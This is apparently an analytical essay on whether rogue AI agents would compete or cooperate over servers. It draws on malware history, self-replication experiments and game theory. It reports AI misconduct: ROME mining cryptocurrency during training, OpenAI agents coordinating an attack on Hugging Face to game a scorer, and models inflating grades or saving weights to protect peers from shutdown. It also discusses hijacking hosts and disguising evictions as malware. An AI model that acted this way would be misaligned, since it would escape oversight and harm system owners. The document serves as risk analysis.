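A home router with 128 MB of memory has less than 1/270 of the memory needed for the 35 GB model's weights alone. A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB, enough to hold the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits with 140 GB left over. It could instead hold 16 copies of the smaller model, two on each chip, with about 5 GB of working memory for each copy.

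Splitting the model across 270 routers would hardly help, because each token would have to pass through all of them in turn. With a delay of 20 milliseconds per router, one token would take more than five seconds and a 500-token reply about 45 minutes, even if the routers computed instantly.

Gaming computers fall between these extremes. Palisade's paper *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites an Epoch AI estimate that a consumer card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 can run models of up to 40 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 20 GB of the card's 32 GB of memory. Models that can break into servers are getting smaller, so the number of suitable hosts could grow even without new chips.

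The host also needs disk space and a fast connection. One of the models in Palisade's experiments, Qwen3.5-122B, has about 119 GB of weights. Copying them takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, but 13 hours from a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. An agent that uses an open-weight model can avoid the upload by having the new host download the weights from a public site, as some of Palisade's agents chose to do.

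### What a router could still do

A router could run the harness, scan for vulnerable machines, and serve as a residential proxy for an agent's traffic. It could also let the agent reach other devices on the same home or office network.

The AI worm that Guan and colleagues built used weak hosts in this way. In its test network, 28 of the 33 hosts had no GPU. The worm installed only its harness on these hosts, and the harness queried a model running elsewhere. The worm reached about 20 hosts in an average run, so at least about 15 of those lacked a GPU.

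It is unclear how many such hosts one GPU could support. Guan and colleagues had only 30 GPUs for all their parallel test networks, so in the main runs a shared pool processed the worm's model queries regardless of which machines it had captured. They acknowledge that a worm starting with a single GPU might have spread more slowly. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm set up a working model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

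Programs that relay traffic can share a router fairly easily, since a harness that mostly waits for answers uses little of the router's capacity. But botnets already compete for routers, and their clean-up routines could terminate an agent's harness even if it weren't named on a kill list.

### Renting, hijacking and stealing access

In 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a "rogue replication" threat model, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown on their own. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) lists three ways a population of such agents could grow. They could run more agents on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a hosted model. They could install an open-weight model on hijacked machines. They could also copy their own weights to outside servers, which they would have to rent or hijack.

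| Source of computing power | What is scarce | Effect of a second user | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Money and accepted accounts | Little, unless the provider runs out of chips | The provider |
| Hijacked AI servers | Reachable, vulnerable machines with enough memory | Less memory and processing time for the first user | The owner or another intruder |
| Stolen access to a hosted model | Working accounts | None on a separate account; a shared account reaches its limits sooner | The provider or the account's owner |

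Renting GPUs is cheap by the standards of a business. Palisade puts the price at $1 to $2 an hour for one A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, and $5 to $8 an hour for two of the newer H100s. A year of nonstop use costs about $9,000 to $18,000 for the A100 and $44,000 to $70,000 for the pair of H100s. An agent that could earn this much would not need to break into servers. It would compete with other agents only as a customer, by driving up prices or taking the last free chips.

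An agent may find it harder to open a cloud account than to pay for one. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for several skills an agent would need to replicate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that models could already start machines at cloud providers and, where security was simple, copy out their own weights, but that they struggled with the providers' identity checks. Those results are more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

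An agent with stolen access to a hosted model needs no GPU, so it could use the model from a router or an old laptop. Criminals already steal such access, a practice that security companies call LLMjacking. A key is as easy to copy as a password, and agents with keys to different accounts would hardly affect each other. The main weakness is that the agent depends on the provider, which can refuse requests, limit their number or close the account. Guan and colleagues point out that none of these controls works against a worm that runs its own model.

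Agents are most likely to interfere with each other on hijacked servers. Two miners can share a processor, but two models may not fit in one chip's memory. If the first model takes 70 GB of an 80 GB chip, a second that needs 35 GB cannot load. The second agent then has to find another host, use a smaller model or remove the first agent. If both agents use the same model, they can instead share one loaded copy of its weights, and each needs only its own working memory.

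### Miners on AI servers

Criminals already fight over AI servers, but they want them for mining cryptocurrency. The best-documented example is ShadowRay 2.0, a campaign against computing clusters that run the Ray software. Ray's developers designed it for closed networks, so anyone who can reach its control page can submit work without a password. In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz reported more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand in early 2024. That count included honeypots, and only some of the servers were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised.

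The intruders looked for powerful machines. Some of their scripts accepted only hosts with at least four processors, and the intruders later raised that minimum to eight. They also sought out clusters with A100 GPUs. They got into clusters with thousands of machines, and at least one of those clusters would have cost more than $3 million a year to rent.

The scripts took only about 60% of a cluster's processing capacity, to avoid attention. The remaining 40% would keep some of the owner's work running, but would be too little for a second intruder who also tried to take 60%. A clean-up script stopped miners that did not use the intruders' mining pool, and other processes using more than a quarter of the processor. It also blocked connections to rival pools and changed the firewall to keep other attackers out.

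Records on captured clusters showed the intruders ending running miners and blocking rival pools, which is better evidence of a real contest than a kill list alone. Lumelsky and Elbaz also concluded that several groups were competing for the same processors. The groups competed even though hundreds of thousands of servers were exposed, perhaps because the same searches led them all to the same machines.

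A rogue AI agent on one of these clusters could lose its host to a miner that wasn't designed to target AI agents. Running a model on a GPU also uses some CPU time, and if the agent's process used more than a quarter of the CPU, the clean-up script could kill it.

The intruders that Lumelsky and Elbaz describe fought mainly over CPUs, but they mined on GPUs too. One hidden miner appeared to use 23.9 GB of GPU memory. If that was all on a single 80 GB GPU, it left about 56 GB, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, though the miner and the model would slow each other down.

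Miners also use chips belonging to companies that host AI applications. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found mining code in 42 applications on Hugging Face and one on Replicate. The Replicate application was presented as a tool for enlarging images and was set up to run on A100 GPUs. Users pay for computing time on Replicate, so the application's users would have paid for someone else's mining.

An AI agent would usually have more to gain from a captured A100 than a miner would. Renting an A100 costs $1 or more an hour, and mining on one must normally earn less than that, or people would rent A100s just to mine. An agent that mined on a captured A100 would therefore earn too little to rent another, so it would do better to run its model on the one it had. If it could not easily find an unused chip, it would have a stronger reason to remove a miner than another miner would.

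### ROME's mining during training

At least one AI agent has reportedly begun mining cryptocurrency without instructions. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained an agent called ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns rewards. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like mining and some like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network.

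The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred, and they coincided with the agent using tools and running code. The agent's logs showed that it had started the actions that led to the traffic. It had diverted GPUs from training to mining, and in one case it had opened a connection to an outside address that could have allowed remote control of the machine. Its task instructions did not include any of this, and the tasks did not require it.

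ROME's mining left less computing power for training. But ROME was already running on Alibaba's machines, so it did not have to break into a host or remove another intruder to get the GPUs. The paper calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training. Its account of the incident doesn't give the amount mined or the owner of the wallet, so it is little evidence that ROME wanted money, let alone that it planned to rent computers with it.

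If the account is right, an agent can start using a host's chips for something the agent's developers never intended. The account does not show what the agent would do if another program were already using those chips.

### Experiments in self-copying

Researchers have tested much more thoroughly whether agents can copy themselves than whether they could find enough hosts. RepliBench covers obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on another machine and keeping the copy running, but it tests these skills separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten tries at each task. This measure is generous because a model that succeeds on 7% of its tries has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

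In 2026, Palisade tested the whole sequence by prompting an agent to break into a server, obtain a login and install a working copy of a model there. The server ran a web application with one flaw that was fairly easy to exploit. Claude and GPT, which have no access to their own weights, installed Qwen3.5-122B. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

| Model that carried out the attack | Model it installed | Successful runs |
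|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7% of all its runs. Progress has still been fast. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6% of its runs.

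Copying the model was often harder than breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 30 of the 47 runs but produced a working copy in only nine. Many of the later failures occurred because the agent filled its context window or the transfer took too long.

In another test, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, then Finland, then India. Each copy attacked the next machine through a different flaw. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped the experiment.

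Palisade supplied the hosts, so a shortage of them could not have limited these results. Every target had suitable GPUs and a planted vulnerability, and the agent knew each target's address. Palisade expects that outside the laboratory, the main bottleneck would probably be finding servers with GPUs that an agent can reach and break into. Guan and colleagues' worm had to discover its targets, but each target also had at least one planted vulnerability, and the network had no active defences.

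The danger from an agent depends far more on factors such as its objectives, persistence and access to networks than on whether it can start another copy, according to a 2025 study mentioned in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

### When hosts would run short

Even a small supply of hosts can be plentiful for a small population. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, *N* agents try to add to their number at regular intervals. An attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a success adds *κ* new agents for each existing one. A fraction *μ* of the agents is also lost in each interval, for instance because defenders find them. The population changes by *N*(*κp* − *μ*) in each interval, so it grows if *κp* is greater than *μ*.

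Crawley and Tanaka keep *κ* constant, which assumes that computing power and stolen accounts never become scarce. They say that *κ* should depend on the population if these do become scarce. The simplest way is to let *κ* fall in proportion to the share of suitable hosts that agents already occupy. Suppose there are 10,000 suitable servers, each with room for one agent, and that a population with plenty of free servers adds 20% and loses 10% in each interval. When 100 servers are occupied, additions fall only to 19.8%, so scarcity makes almost no difference. When 5,000 are occupied, additions fall to 10%, matching losses, and growth stops.

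A shortage of suitable servers could matter earlier if agents need to work together. In the main version of Crawley and Tanaka's model, a larger group is more likely to succeed in its attacks, so a population grows if it is above a critical size and shrinks if it is below it. If there were too few suitable servers to host a population of that size, one that relied on hijacked servers could never reach it. A population that could also rent chips or steal access to hosted models might still reach it.

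Mining malware could make servers scarce before AI agents had spread at all. If miners already held 4,000 of the 10,000 servers, the first agent would find a miner on two in five of the servers it broke into. It would be far less likely to meet another AI agent until thousands were running. Rogue agents' first fights over AI servers may therefore be with ordinary mining malware.

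## Whether copies of one agent would fight each other

When rogue agents do meet on a server, they may well be copies of one model. There is a simple argument that copies would leave each other alone. They have the same weights and therefore the same goals, and those goals do not depend on which copy achieves them. Copies can also recognise each other. So a copy gains nothing by evicting another, which would have used the host for the same purpose.

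One copy might still shut another down, for instance if both were doing the same work on one chip. But if the argument is right, the other copy would have no reason to resist. Similarly, a new copy of Mirai signals an older copy of the same build to stop, and the operator still has one working bot on the device.

### Goals that refer to the agent itself

Two copies of an agent can have identically worded goals and still be rivals if the goal refers to the copy that holds it. If the goal is "I keep running", each copy is trying to keep itself running, and they cannot both succeed on a server with room for only one. A goal such as "this task gets done" describes the same outcome whichever copy holds it.

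Suppose copy A would finish the task with 90% probability if it had the server, and copy B with 60%. If the copies care only about the task, both want A to have the server. If each cares about its own survival, B wants to stay on the server whatever the percentages are.

An agent that cares only about a task also has a reason to keep running, because it can't finish the task once someone shuts it down. But that reason disappears if another copy can take over. Something like this happened before the 2026 multi-agent break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work on hacking tasks in isolation, found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. The agent that started the main message board later heard from a newcomer with the same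 task and a much larger remaining budget. It sent the newcomer its notes so that the newcomer could take over the research.

The first agent didn't have to stop running to do this, so the handover is only mild evidence that it cared more about the task than about itself. Training may not settle which of these an agent cares about more. If a model trains alone, the goals "the task gets done" and "I get the task done" earn the same reward. The difference would matter only later, when the agent met a copy that could do the task instead.

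### How copies drift apart

A model's behaviour depends on its weights and on the text it is working from, including its instructions, notes and the results of earlier commands. Two copies therefore start to differ as soon as they read different things.

About 95% of the agents on OpenAI's message board were instances of one unreleased model, yet they sometimes reached opposite conclusions. Most of those active at the time joined the attack on Hugging Face, but one decided the attack was malicious and stayed out. Another agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the other agents for consent. One of them vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it.

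Copies that want the same thing can still fight if their memories differ. In the example above, B might have read records suggesting that A's method would fail. Both copies would still care only about the task, but each would think that it should have the server.

Different instructions can divide copies more directly. A person who captured one copy could tell it to work for someone else, with no change to its weights. An agent might also rewrite its own instructions, or summarise them badly when its memory fills up.

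Further training changes an agent's weights, so the result is no longer strictly a copy. Moving to a smaller host can also change them, for example if the agent stores its weights at 4 bits instead of 16 to fit them on a cheaper chip. The new model probably has much the same goals, but it may make different choices in close cases.

How much this drift matters depends on where an agent's goals come from. If they come mostly from the weights, copies with different memories will tend to disagree about methods, and may be able to resolve those disagreements by exchanging evidence. If they come mostly from the instructions, changing one sentence in a copy's instructions could make it a rival.

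### Recognising a copy

Mirai's variants fight because they work for different operators, though their code may differ very little. The Mirai descendant that taogoldi analysed compares the address of the server it has reached with one stored in the program, and rejects commands if they differ. Replacing the stored address would produce an almost identical bot that worked for someone else.

Mirai identifies its own copies only by the port they use, so it would also shut down for a rival's variant that kept the same port.

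An AI agent could check much more thoroughly. If it had full control of a host, it could hash another agent's weights and compare the result with the hash of its own. A match would prove that the weights were identical, but the agent would also have to read the other's instructions and notes to find out what it was trying to do, and the other agent might have encrypted or faked them.

Over a network, an agent may have only messages by which to identify another agent. On OpenAI's message board, any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys. METR counted at least 19 agents that published keys and 429 signed messages by the end of that day. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

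A valid signature proves that the sender has a certain key, but not which model the sender is or what its goals are. A complete copy of an agent would have the key too, as would anyone who stole it, so a signature can't distinguish a copy that still has the original goals from one that has new instructions.

### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

Copies that each want to keep running might still share a host, because each can expect the other to make the same choice. Suppose two copies are on one server, and each must decide whether to share the server or try to evict the other, without knowing what the other will decide. The table gives the first copy's payoff.

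| First copy's choice | Second copy shares | Second copy evicts |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 3 | 0 |
| Evict | 4 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each copy does better by evicting, no matter what the other does, but both do better if they share than if they fight. The dilemma arises only because each copy counts just its own payoff. The combined payoff is 6 if both share, 4 if only one evicts and 2 if they fight, so if the copies cared about the total, neither would want to evict.

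Let *p* be the probability that the second copy makes the same choice as the first. If the first copy shares, it gets 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 3*p*. If it evicts, it gets 1 with probability *p* and 4 otherwise, for an expected payoff of *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*. Sharing is better when 3*p* > 4 − 3*p*, which means *p* > 2/3. At *p* = 0.9, for example, sharing is worth 2.7 and evicting 1.3.

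The threshold for *p* depends on how well two copies can share. A payoff of 3 for sharing assumes that each copy gets more than half of what a lone occupant would, which is possible if they use one loaded set of weights. If each got exactly half, the payoff would be 2 and *p* would have to exceed 0.8.

The usual objection is that the first copy's choice does not cause the second copy's choice. Evicting yields 4 instead of 3 if the second copy is going to share, and 1 instead of 0 if it is going to evict, so evicting is better in both cases, however similar the copies are. On this view, the first copy can use *p* to estimate how likely the second is to share, but cannot influence what it does.

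The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that a dilemma of this kind is a version of Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, you can take either a closed box alone or the box and a smaller, visible prize. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in the box only if it predicted that you would take the box alone. People who take only the box usually end up richer, but taking both always adds the smaller prize to whatever is in the box. Lewis thought it rational to take both, and by the same reasoning to defect against a twin, but philosophers still disagree about this.

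For AI copies, the answer depends partly on whether the choice is a policy for all the copies or an action for one of them. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so two copies with the same weights and the same text can act differently. Suppose each copy shares with probability *q*, independently of the other. Each copy's expected payoff is then 1 + 2*q*, which rises from 1 if they always evict to 3 if they always share. A developer, or an agent writing instructions for its future copies, would therefore do best to make them always share. The objection applies only to a single copy that is already on the host and takes the other's behaviour as given.

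In practice, one copy usually already occupies the server when another breaks in. Their situations therefore differ, and the newcomer can't assume that the occupant will act as it does. Copies could still follow a common rule, such as "a newcomer leaves an existing copy alone". The rule would protect each copy on servers it already occupied, but it would also have to leave alone any copy it found on a new server.

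### Selection for agents that seize hosts

Even if most copies are peaceful, a few aggressive ones could take over the population. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would favour selfish AI systems. By the same reasoning, variants that seize more hosts would leave more copies, so aggressive agents would become more common even if nobody wanted them to.

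Selection of this kind requires that agents differ in how readily they seize hosts, that their copies inherit the difference, and that seizing hosts leads to more copies overall. The last requirement can fail if evictions alert the owners of hosts, or if an agent spends so long fighting that a peaceful one spreads faster.

Agents that seize hosts could become common with only a small advantage, if it lasts. If one agent in 1,000 seized hosts and such agents left 10% more copies per generation than the others, they would make up half the population after about 73 generations. In Palisade's chain of three self-copying steps, each step took an average of 54 minutes, and at that pace 73 generations would take less than three days. Outside the laboratory, finding suitable servers would probably take much longer.

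The outcome also depends on which agents meet. With the payoffs in the table, a lone evictor among agents that share gets 4 while they get 3, so evictors spread. As evictors become common, they meet each other more often and get only 1 each when they do. But if each agent meets its own type with probability *p*, the calculation is the same as for the twins, and agents that share leave more copies when *p* is greater than 2/3. *p* could be that high if copies mostly spread to neighbouring machines, but not if they scanned the internet at random, as Mirai does.

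Exact copying prevents selection because it leaves no inherited differences between agents. If every new agent has the same weights and starts with the same fixed instructions, one copy may still leave more descendants than another, perhaps because it landed in a network full of vulnerable servers, but its descendants will be no more aggressive than the rest. Checking a hash after each transfer would catch virtually any accidental change to the weights. Mirai, by contrast, changed quickly because people kept editing it.

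Copies with identical weights could still come to fight each other if they pass on what they have learned. On OpenAI's message board, one agent got round the crowded main list by making a mailbox for itself, and others copied the idea without any change to their weights. METR counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by 13 July. A note advising agents to evict others first could spread in the same way, especially if the agents that followed it got more hosts and passed the note to their copies. Agents could prevent this by starting every copy from the original instructions, but the copies would then lose useful discoveries too.

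### Public-goods games between copies

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether models cooperate more when they believe they are playing against themselves. They used a public-goods game, which resembles the twin dilemma. In each of 20 rounds, each player receives 10 points and decides how many to put in a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. With two players, each point contributed returns only 0.8 to the player who gave it, so a player always scores more by keeping it. But if both contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points, compared with 10 if both keep everything.

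In the first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The researchers told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they were playing themselves. They also told each model to favour the common good, to maximise its own points, or simply to follow the rules. Each combination ran for 100 games.

The table shows how many more points per round each model gave on average when it believed it was playing itself. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

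| Model | Both told to favour the group, Study 1 | Same, Study 2 | Both told to maximise own points, Study 1 | Same, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In Study 1, when models thought they were facing themselves, those told to be selfish became more generous and those told to favour the group became less generous. Long and Teplica suggest that the latter may have worried that an equally capable opponent would take advantage of them.

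The effect was much smaller in Study 2, and for some models it changed direction. The researchers had reworded the instructions, stopped asking for reasons before each move and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round. They made these changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most. The repetition may have affected Study 1, since Sonnet 4 complained in one game about a seventh reminder and read it as stressing competition.

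Only Study 3 used real copies. Four instances of one model played each other in 50 games for each set of instructions, and the researchers again varied whether they told the players who their opponents were. When instructed to favour the group, Sonnet 4 gave as much as 2.5 points more per round if it was told it was playing itself, and Llama 4 gave as much as 1.5 more. When instructed to be selfish, Qwen3 also gave as much as 2.5 more, but Llama 4 gave less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. In all, 7 of the 12 comparisons were significant.

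Copies that reliably made the same choice would do best by contributing everything. But when four copies of Llama 4 received only the rules, their contributions fell towards zero by the end, whether or not they knew they were playing with copies of themselves. All four models tested are old by late 2026, and they had no use for the points, so newer agents competing for a real server might behave quite differently. The results are still evidence against assuming that copies will cooperate as soon as they recognise each other.

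### Protecting other models from shutdown

Potter and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to eviction, in which a model's work could lead to another model's shutdown. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompts never mentioned protecting the other model. The tested model learned about its relationship with the other model from documents it came across during its task.

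*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, which replicated part of the study with five models, describes the tests. In one, the model is told to move files off a server that is about to close, but only those updated in 2025 or later. The other agent's weights date from 2024, so the model should leave them behind. In another, the model grades 20 answers that are bad enough to require the other agent's shutdown. The researchers checked whether models saved the weights anyway, inflated the grades or disabled the shutdown setting. A separate test checked whether a model graded honestly only when it thought someone was watching.

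They also varied how well the two agents had worked together, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. In most scenarios, the replication confirmed that models protect a trusted partner more than a bad one. The effect sizes were less stable. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The replication also gives its sample size inconsistently, as both 50 and 100 runs per condition.

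The study's most useful addition was a test of four models in which the researchers replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept everything else the same. The models protected the human about as much as the AI agent. This suggests that they were generally reluctant to harm a colleague, rather than loyal to other AI systems. That reluctance might protect a rival system as well as a copy, and a copy with a bad record might get little protection.

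Further training can change how a model protects its peers. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the rate of saving a peer's weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8% over two later stages of training, while the rate of behaving well only when watched rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. Two versions of one model could therefore treat each other differently even if they were about equally likely to protect peers overall.

These tests leave out the main reason for a fight over a host. The model gains nothing from its peer's shutdown, so it can protect the peer by disobeying an instruction and give up little else. An agent that needs a server would lose something useful by leaving a copy running there.

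### Copies on OpenAI's message board

The agents on OpenAI's message board sometimes gave something up for each other. OpenAI had assigned them tasks from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that require an agent to obtain a secret string through one particular flaw. The exercises' developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for a way to cheat that would work for everyone, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scoring worked.

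Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs or ruin their chances of passing. One agent, at another's urging, tested a way of resetting its machine, and its run ended right afterwards. METR did not notice agents free-riding by leaving the generally useful work to others, and found very little explicit trading of favours.

Many of the agents that made these sacrifices had little to lose, however. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets. Others had already seen the secret string by a forbidden route and believed the scorer would disqualify them. One of these still had a very large budget and hesitated to end its run, but it agreed after other agents pressed it, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

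The hesitation suggests that the agents cared about their own tasks as well as the group's. One promised to take part in a risky experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another prepared an experiment that would have helped the others learn more about the scorer, but deleted it minutes before submitting its work because the experiment might spoil its own result. Copies that cared only about the group's success might have made the same choices if they thought the experiments weren't worth running, but the second agent also weighed the risk to its own score.

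It is hard to know how far shared weights explain the cooperation. About 5% of the agents were a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used the same board. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. METR also had AI agents examine the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. The examining agents classified 97 as interested in the scorer and only 21 as wanting to help or repay other agents. METR had no time to check these classifications closely. It used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of its analysis and warns that the model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

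The agents also ran in separate sandboxes, so none had to remove another to keep running. They came closer to competing when they shared files. In one group, an agent called B was responsible for a file that the others needed, but the file disappeared and B stopped answering. An agent called D announced a countdown, waited for objections and uploaded a replacement. When B returned, it thanked D and left D in charge of the file. Elsewhere, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied. Another agent had asked for a shared repository to be left alone. When it found that someone had changed the repository anyway, it blamed a "reckless or malign" agent and decided to reverse the change at once.

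## Whether rival AI systems would fight, divide hosts or bargain

Copies of one agent might leave each other alone because each would use a server for the same purpose, but rival systems would not have that reason. If one rogue agent is trying to earn money and another is working on a mathematical problem, every server that one holds is unavailable for the other's work. They might fight over servers, use different ones or come to an agreement.

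Eviction seems most likely on a single server with one good chip. An agent with full control of the machine can end another agent's process almost instantly and take over the whole chip. If it shares, it loses memory and computing time for as long as the other agent stays, and the other agent might evict it first. Operators of mining malware face the same choice and usually program their miners to evict rivals.

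Rival AI systems may also rarely end up on the same hosts. Hajime and Mozi hardly overlapped because they broke into different products, and AI systems could overlap even less if one hijacked servers while the other rented chips or used stolen accounts. But an AI agent that runs short of hosts can look for new ways to break in by itself, whereas Hajime and Mozi needed a person to update them. Rival agents would therefore probably start to target the same hosts as hosts became scarce.

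The case for an agreement is that fighting is wasteful.

### Fearon's bargaining model

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states go to war when fighting harms both sides. If they agreed in advance to the outcome they expected, they would avoid that harm.

The same reasoning applies to hosts. Suppose a pool of servers is worth 10 to whichever system controls all of it. Two systems are equally likely to win a fight, and each would lose 2 from crashed servers, wasted computing time and owners noticing. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than 3, so they could agree on anything between 3–7 and 7–3.

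When one system is more likely to win, the range of splits that both would accept shifts in its favor but does not disappear. If the pool is worth 10, fighting costs each system 2, and the first system would win 80% of the time, then fighting is worth 6 to the first system and nothing to the second. Both would therefore accept any split that gives the first system between 6 and 10. In general, if the first system wins with probability *p* and the costs of fighting are *c*₁ and *c*₂ as shares of the pool, both accept a split when the first system's share is between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂. The width of this range is the combined cost of fighting.

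Two systems therefore have little room for agreement when a fight would do them little harm. If each lost only 0.1 from the fighting itself, the range of divisions both would accept at even odds would run from 4.9 to 5.1, and a small misjudgement by either side could lead to an offer outside it. Malware operators are close to this position because the host's owner bears most of the damage.

Fearon considers three reasons why rational opponents might still fight: they hide their strength, they cannot trust each other's promises, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over.

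### Hidden strength

Suppose each system thinks it has a 75% chance of winning. Each then values a fight at 7.5 − 2 = 5.5 and will accept no less, so together they demand 11 from a pool worth only 10. At least one of them must be too optimistic, and they could find out by comparing their strength honestly.

Each side gains by exaggerating its strength, and proving that it has an advantage can destroy the advantage. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise. Japan had better intelligence and knew its own army's abilities, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

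An AI agent could face the same difficulty. If it has found a flaw that lets it into all of a rival's servers, it can describe the flaw to prove its strength, but the rival will then fix the flaw. The agent could instead demonstrate the attack on one server, though a rival that keeps good records might work out the method.

Uncertainty about a rival's strength better explains why conflicts start than why they last. Powell (2006) notes in *War as a Commitment Problem* that fighters in civil wars usually understand each other's abilities after a few years. AI systems that met on hundreds of servers a day might learn much faster. However, newly discovered software flaws would keep changing the odds, so their estimates of each other's strength could soon be out of date.

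### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to.

In the pool example, suppose a system that strikes first wins 75% of the time. Striking first is then worth 5.5 to either system, and no split of 10 can give both that much. If the first to strike won only 60% of the time, striking first would be worth 4, and neither system would gain by it under any split from 4–6 to 6–4.

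Striking first gives a system a nearly total advantage on a single server, but the advantage may be much smaller across thousands of servers, because a system that loses one can retaliate on others. Suppose two systems agree to an even split that gives each of them 5 per round. A surprise attack gives the attacker 8 once, and every later round is a fight that gives it 3. If the contest continues after each round with probability *q*, the attacker's expected total is 5/(1 − *q*) if it keeps the agreement and 8 + 3*q*/(1 − *q*) if it breaks it. Keeping the agreement is better when *q* is above 0.6.

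Fearon points out that the prospect of future dealings doesn't deter betrayal when the first betrayal eliminates the victim for good. An AI system could eliminate a rival this way by exploiting a single flaw present on all of the rival's servers. Retaliation also requires knowing whom to blame, and an agent could make an eviction look like the work of ordinary cryptomining malware.

### Early systems and latecomers

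An early system might attack a later one because it expects to be overtaken. Suppose the pool is worth 10 this month and 10 next month, and the winner of a fight this month keeps it for both. The early system would have a 90% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance next month, because the newcomer is growing.

If the early system attacks now, it can expect 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16. If it waits, the newcomer can offer it all of this month's value, which is 10. But next month the newcomer could get 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 by fighting, so it will leave the early system no more than 4. Waiting is worth at most 14, so the early system attacks.

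Fighting now is worth nothing to the newcomer, since 0.1 × 20 − 2 = 0. Both systems would therefore be better off with a deal that gave the early system 17 over the two months and the newcomer 3. But the newcomer cannot commit to accepting 3 next month, when it could get 6 by fighting. As Fearon explains, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect the other side to attack.

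Powell traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. AI systems could grow much faster than states, so power could shift between them more quickly. If every copy kept copying itself at the pace of Palisade's self-copying agents, a population would grow sixteenfold in less than four hours, provided it could find enough hosts.

The early system would have to notice the newcomer in time and find all its copies. It might do better to repair the flaws that newcomers could use to enter, as the intruder behind DripDropper did on a server. How much time it had would depend on the size of its lead. The scenario in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) puts two companies only one month behind the leader.

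A newcomer could try to avoid an attack by promising to stay small, but the early system would need some way to count the newcomer's copies. Fearon thinks the fear of being overtaken has more often been one of several causes of a war than the only cause.

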